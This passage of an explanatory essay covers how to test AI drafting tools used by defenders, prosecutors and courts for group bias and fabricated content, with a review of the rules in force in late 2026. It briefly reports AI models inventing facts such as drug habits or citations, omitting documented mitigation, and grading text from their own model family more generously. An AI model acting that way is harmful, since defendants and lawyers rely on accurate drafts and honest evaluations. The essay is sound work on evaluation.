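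Legal AI needs more testing than a security check. New York's courts let judges and staff use only approved AI programs, but under the courts' policy, approval concerns technical safety and doesn't make a program suitable for a particular task. The initial list included ChatGPT, although the same policy classes general-purpose programs as unsuitable for legal writing. The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) also describes a two-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot Chat with more than 200 participants, whose feedback was mostly positive. User feedback can reveal that a tool is clumsy, but it can't reveal a gap between groups, because each user sees only their own results.

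The next step is a paired test on local case files, because a vendor's general test may miss facts that matter under local law. One defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* described a client who had grown up with a violent father. That history allowed the judge to sentence the client one degree lower, which meant three to five years instead of five to ten. Omitting such a fact should count as a serious failure, even if the rest of the memorandum is excellent.

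The office should set its release thresholds before it sees any results, and retest whenever the model, the standard prompt or the search collection changes. A short test on a fixed set of files can catch a large change quickly, but each retest should also include some new files.

Once lawyers are using the tool, the office should check a random sample of real drafts against the case files. Real clients differ in too many ways for this check to replace a paired test, but the check can show that lawyers are using the tool for work nobody tested. If 5 per cent of drafts contain a serious fault, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

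Clients, opposing lawyers and probation officers also need a way to complain. The office should respond to a complaint about bias by running a paired test on the file of the client concerned. Whoever handles complaints should be able to suspend the tool, and should not be the person who chose it.

Finally, the office should publish what it tested and what went wrong. Walia and colleagues set a good example when they validated California's redaction tool and reported the cues it missed.

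### MERCI Cards and audit trails

*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes a standard record for AI systems in high-stakes work. A team fills in a new card each time it revises and evaluates its system, even if it never releases that version. The card lists the model, prompt, background material, scoring criteria and their weights, with the reasons for each choice. It also records human and automated scores separately, and the decision that followed. The automated grader should come from a different model family than the model that writes the text, because models tend to give higher scores to text from their own family.

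The release rule has two parts:

release only if the average score ≥ the overall threshold, and every criterion's score ≥ its own floor

The floors keep a strong average from hiding a serious weakness. Komarla and Szymanski's main example is Redo.io, the platform that drafts statistical reports for Racial Justice Act claims. In the round they describe, a GPT model and three experts scored 30 reports written by a version of Claude Opus. The average was 0.92 out of 1 from the GPT model and 0.88 from the experts, but the GPT model gave only 0.74 for comparing statistical methods and 0.75 for explaining the limits of the data. The team decided to revise the system instead of releasing it.

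The example also shows how hard the method is to follow. Komarla and Szymanski acknowledge that the team set no minimum scores in advance, so the results could have influenced what the team counted as a pass. The experts barely agreed (0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which the team blamed on unclear criteria. The experts also gave the system 0.96 for explaining the limits of the data, so whether it failed on that criterion depends on who did the scoring.

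Komarla and Szymanski concede that most lawyers would struggle to read a MERCI Card, and that it can't establish why a score changed. The cards also lack a paired test. An office could add one by applying each floor to each group separately. Suppose the floor for mentioning a documented illness is 90 per cent, and the tool mentions it in 95 per cent of drafts for White defendants and 85 per cent for Black defendants. The tool would pass on its average of 90 per cent but fail for Black defendants.

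Pulvino and his co-authors make several proposals of their own:

- Developers and independent researchers should both test legal tools extensively, and developers should disclose the risks and what they tested.
- The American Bar Association (ABA) should tell lawyers to try varied prompts and compare the answers.
- The ABA should consider requiring lawyers to disclose AI use to the court and the other side. Vendors would then have a reason to build audit trails, which are saved records of prompts and answers, and researchers might eventually use those records as test data.
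- Researchers should study whether a prompt that tells the model to flag legal problems, or to withhold an answer when it is uncertain, reduces built-in bias.

A lawyer can vary the prompt to see how unstable the answers are, but needs a paired test to find group bias. Disclosure alone shows only that a lawyer used AI. An audit trail is more useful, but it can create work and legal risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which police in Hertfordshire, England, used language models to write witness statements. The officers saved time, but their colleagues and the Crown Prosecution Service had more work because they had to disclose every version. A defender's prompts may reveal the defence strategy, so those records should normally stay inside the office.

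### Different thresholds for defenders and prosecutors

Both offices should reject a tool that treats comparable defendants differently by more than the agreed margin. Beyond that, they need different standards:

| What the office tests | Public defender | Prosecutor |
|---|---|---|
| Documented mitigation | The draft uses nearly all of it | A short summary is acceptable if it is accurate |
| Unsupported claims about danger or drug use | None in the sample | None in the sample |
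| Legal problems and favourable evidence | The draft uses them for the client | The tool alerts the prosecutor, who may have to disclose them |
| Overall harshness | The draft never argues for a longer sentence | The sentence requested follows the office's policy |

Suppose a defender's office and a prosecutor's office test the same tool, and neither finds a gap between groups. In the defender's test, one draft in ten says without support that the client may be a danger to the public. The defender should not use the tool for full memoranda. It might still be good enough to summarise medical records, but the office should test that task separately first. In the prosecutor's test, the drafts are accurate but ask for six months in jail for first-time shoplifters, when the office's policy is to ask for probation. The prosecutor should reject the tool for those cases until the vendor or the office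 corrects it, even though it is equally harsh to every group.

The comparison with policy matters because voters elect most local US prosecutors. Some prosecutors have promised not to pursue certain minor offences, and Pulvino and his co-authors point out that GPT-3.5 recommended charges in such cases. They worry that private companies' models could quietly replace the priorities voters chose. Another model could be too lenient for a prosecutor elected to be tougher. To test for either problem, experienced prosecutors should write down the sentence their policy supports for each test file before they see the tool's draft.

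A tool can meet the strict threshold of zero unsupported claims in testing and still produce them later. If lawyers find none in 60 randomly chosen drafts, as many as about 5 per cent of all drafts could still contain one. An invented drug habit is especially serious in a prosecution draft, because the defendant had no part in choosing the tool. The prosecutor should therefore also check every aggravating fact in every draft before filing it.

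### What the rules require in late 2026

| Rule or guidance | Status | Checking for false content | Testing for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI | Advice, since July 2024 | Yes | No specific duty |
| ABA Formal Opinion 517, on jury selection | Advice, since July 2025 | Not its subject | Lawyers should learn how a juror-selection program works |
| New York's Part 161, for court papers | In force since 1 June 2026; its model rule is optional for each court | Yes, under the model rule and older duties | No |
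| New York's interim policy, for judges and court staff | Binding since October 2025 | Yes | Users must review each output for bias, but need not run comparative tests |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | In force, but these duties start on 2 December 2027 | Accuracy requirements | Yes, for systems the Act covers |
| Probation checklist for England and Wales | Academic proposal, July 2026 | Proposed as part of wider checks | Proposed as part of wider checks |

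The ABA's opinions interpret its model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only where a state has adopted them. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's summary, Opinion 512 requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limits, and managers to set clear policies on its use. Pulvino and his co-authors argue that this understanding includes known biases. Opinion 517 comes closer to a duty to investigate discrimination, but it concerns software that ranks potential jurors.

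Part 161, in the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), covers civil and criminal cases. Its policy is that courts should neither ban the use of AI in preparing papers nor make lawyers disclose it, the opposite of what Pulvino and his co-authors recommend. If a court adopts the model rule, a lawyer who signs a paper certifies that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The rule would prohibit inventing a drug habit but not leaving out a real illness. According to the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts*, this rule and the court staff policy largely restate existing ethical duties.

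The emphasis on fabrication is understandable, because *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* cites a tracker that had recorded 1,345 incidents of invented citations by April 2026.

The EU AI Act has the clearest binding duty to test. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for possible bias and test the system before sale, using measures and thresholds they set beforehand. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include helping a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. A tool that drafts sentencing decisions for a judge would normally count as high-risk, but on a plain reading a defence lawyer's tool would not, because the lawyer acts for the client.

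Prosecutors' tools are harder to classify. Some European countries treat prosecutors as part of the judiciary. The Act counts prosecuting authorities as law enforcement and has a separate category for certain law-enforcement uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence. A tool that only drafts sentencing arguments may fall outside both the judicial and law-enforcement categories.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. It also gives organisations a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. This could help testers who need to know people's ethnicity to compare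 results.

Probation services matter because their staff write presentence reports. In England and Wales, an AI tool had summarised more than 800,000 probation meetings by June 2026. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues want the service to complete and publish a checklist before adopting any AI system, and to keep reviewing the system afterwards. The probation inspectorate published their paper but has not necessarily adopted their views. A 2024 Council of Europe recommendation on AI in prisons and probation is also non-binding advice to governments.

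### Should testing be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory testing is that defendants can't protect themselves. They don't choose the prosecutor's software and will never see the memorandum it would have written about a different defendant. Vendors have little reason to publish bad results, and busy lawyers may not look for them. One defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* wanted regulation to require human checks, because people short of time would be tempted to accept what the AI wrote.

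The strongest objection to requiring tests is that they take time and money that small defence offices may not have. If a lawyer needs 15 minutes to score each of 800 drafts, one test takes 200 hours. Some public defenders in Louisiana have had caseloads of up to 1,000 clients, which leaves about two hours per client in a 2,000-hour working year. The test would take up the time for 100 clients, and the office might have to repeat it after the next update. One interviewee, a private lawyer who takes on public defence cases, couldn't afford a standard legal database. A ban on untested tools could leave small defence offices without the AI help that prosecutors have.

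Confidentiality makes local testing even harder. The interviewees would not put identifying client information into a system without formal approval. Two described court orders that let defenders see sensitive evidence only if they keep it out of AI systems. Records held by an AI provider may also lose lawyer–client privilege. An office could use invented case files or run an open model on its own computers, but invented files are less realistic, and the office would learn little about a commercial product from testing an open model.

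These objections are much weaker for vendors and large public agencies. A reasonable law would require vendors to test each product for the uses they advertise, and require prosecutors' offices and courts to test a product before adopting it. A state agency or defenders' association could run one shared test for small defence offices, using files that several offices had prepared and anonymised. The small offices would still have to check every draft, but would not need to run their own 800-draft experiment before using a tool.

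Compulsory testing could also lead people to trust a passing result too much. New York's court advisory committee uses the term "bias laundering" for cases where a biased system's output looks like neutral statistics, and a certificate could make a biased system look neutral in the same way. The New Atlantis objects more broadly that a language model, however accurate it becomes, can't explain and answer for a decision as a prosecutor can. Passing a test doesn't change that, so the prosecutor who signs a memorandum should remain responsible for all of it. The law should also prevent a prosecutor's office from using a general pass to dismiss evidence of bias in a particular case.

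Precise wording would help too. Instead of calling a tool "fair" or "bias-free", a vendor could publish a notice like this:

> In 100 robbery and drug cases, the March version wrote between 18 fewer and 42 more words of mitigation for White defendants than for Black defendants. We tested only defence memoranda, and did not test fraud cases or the effect of dialect. This result no longer applies once the model changes.
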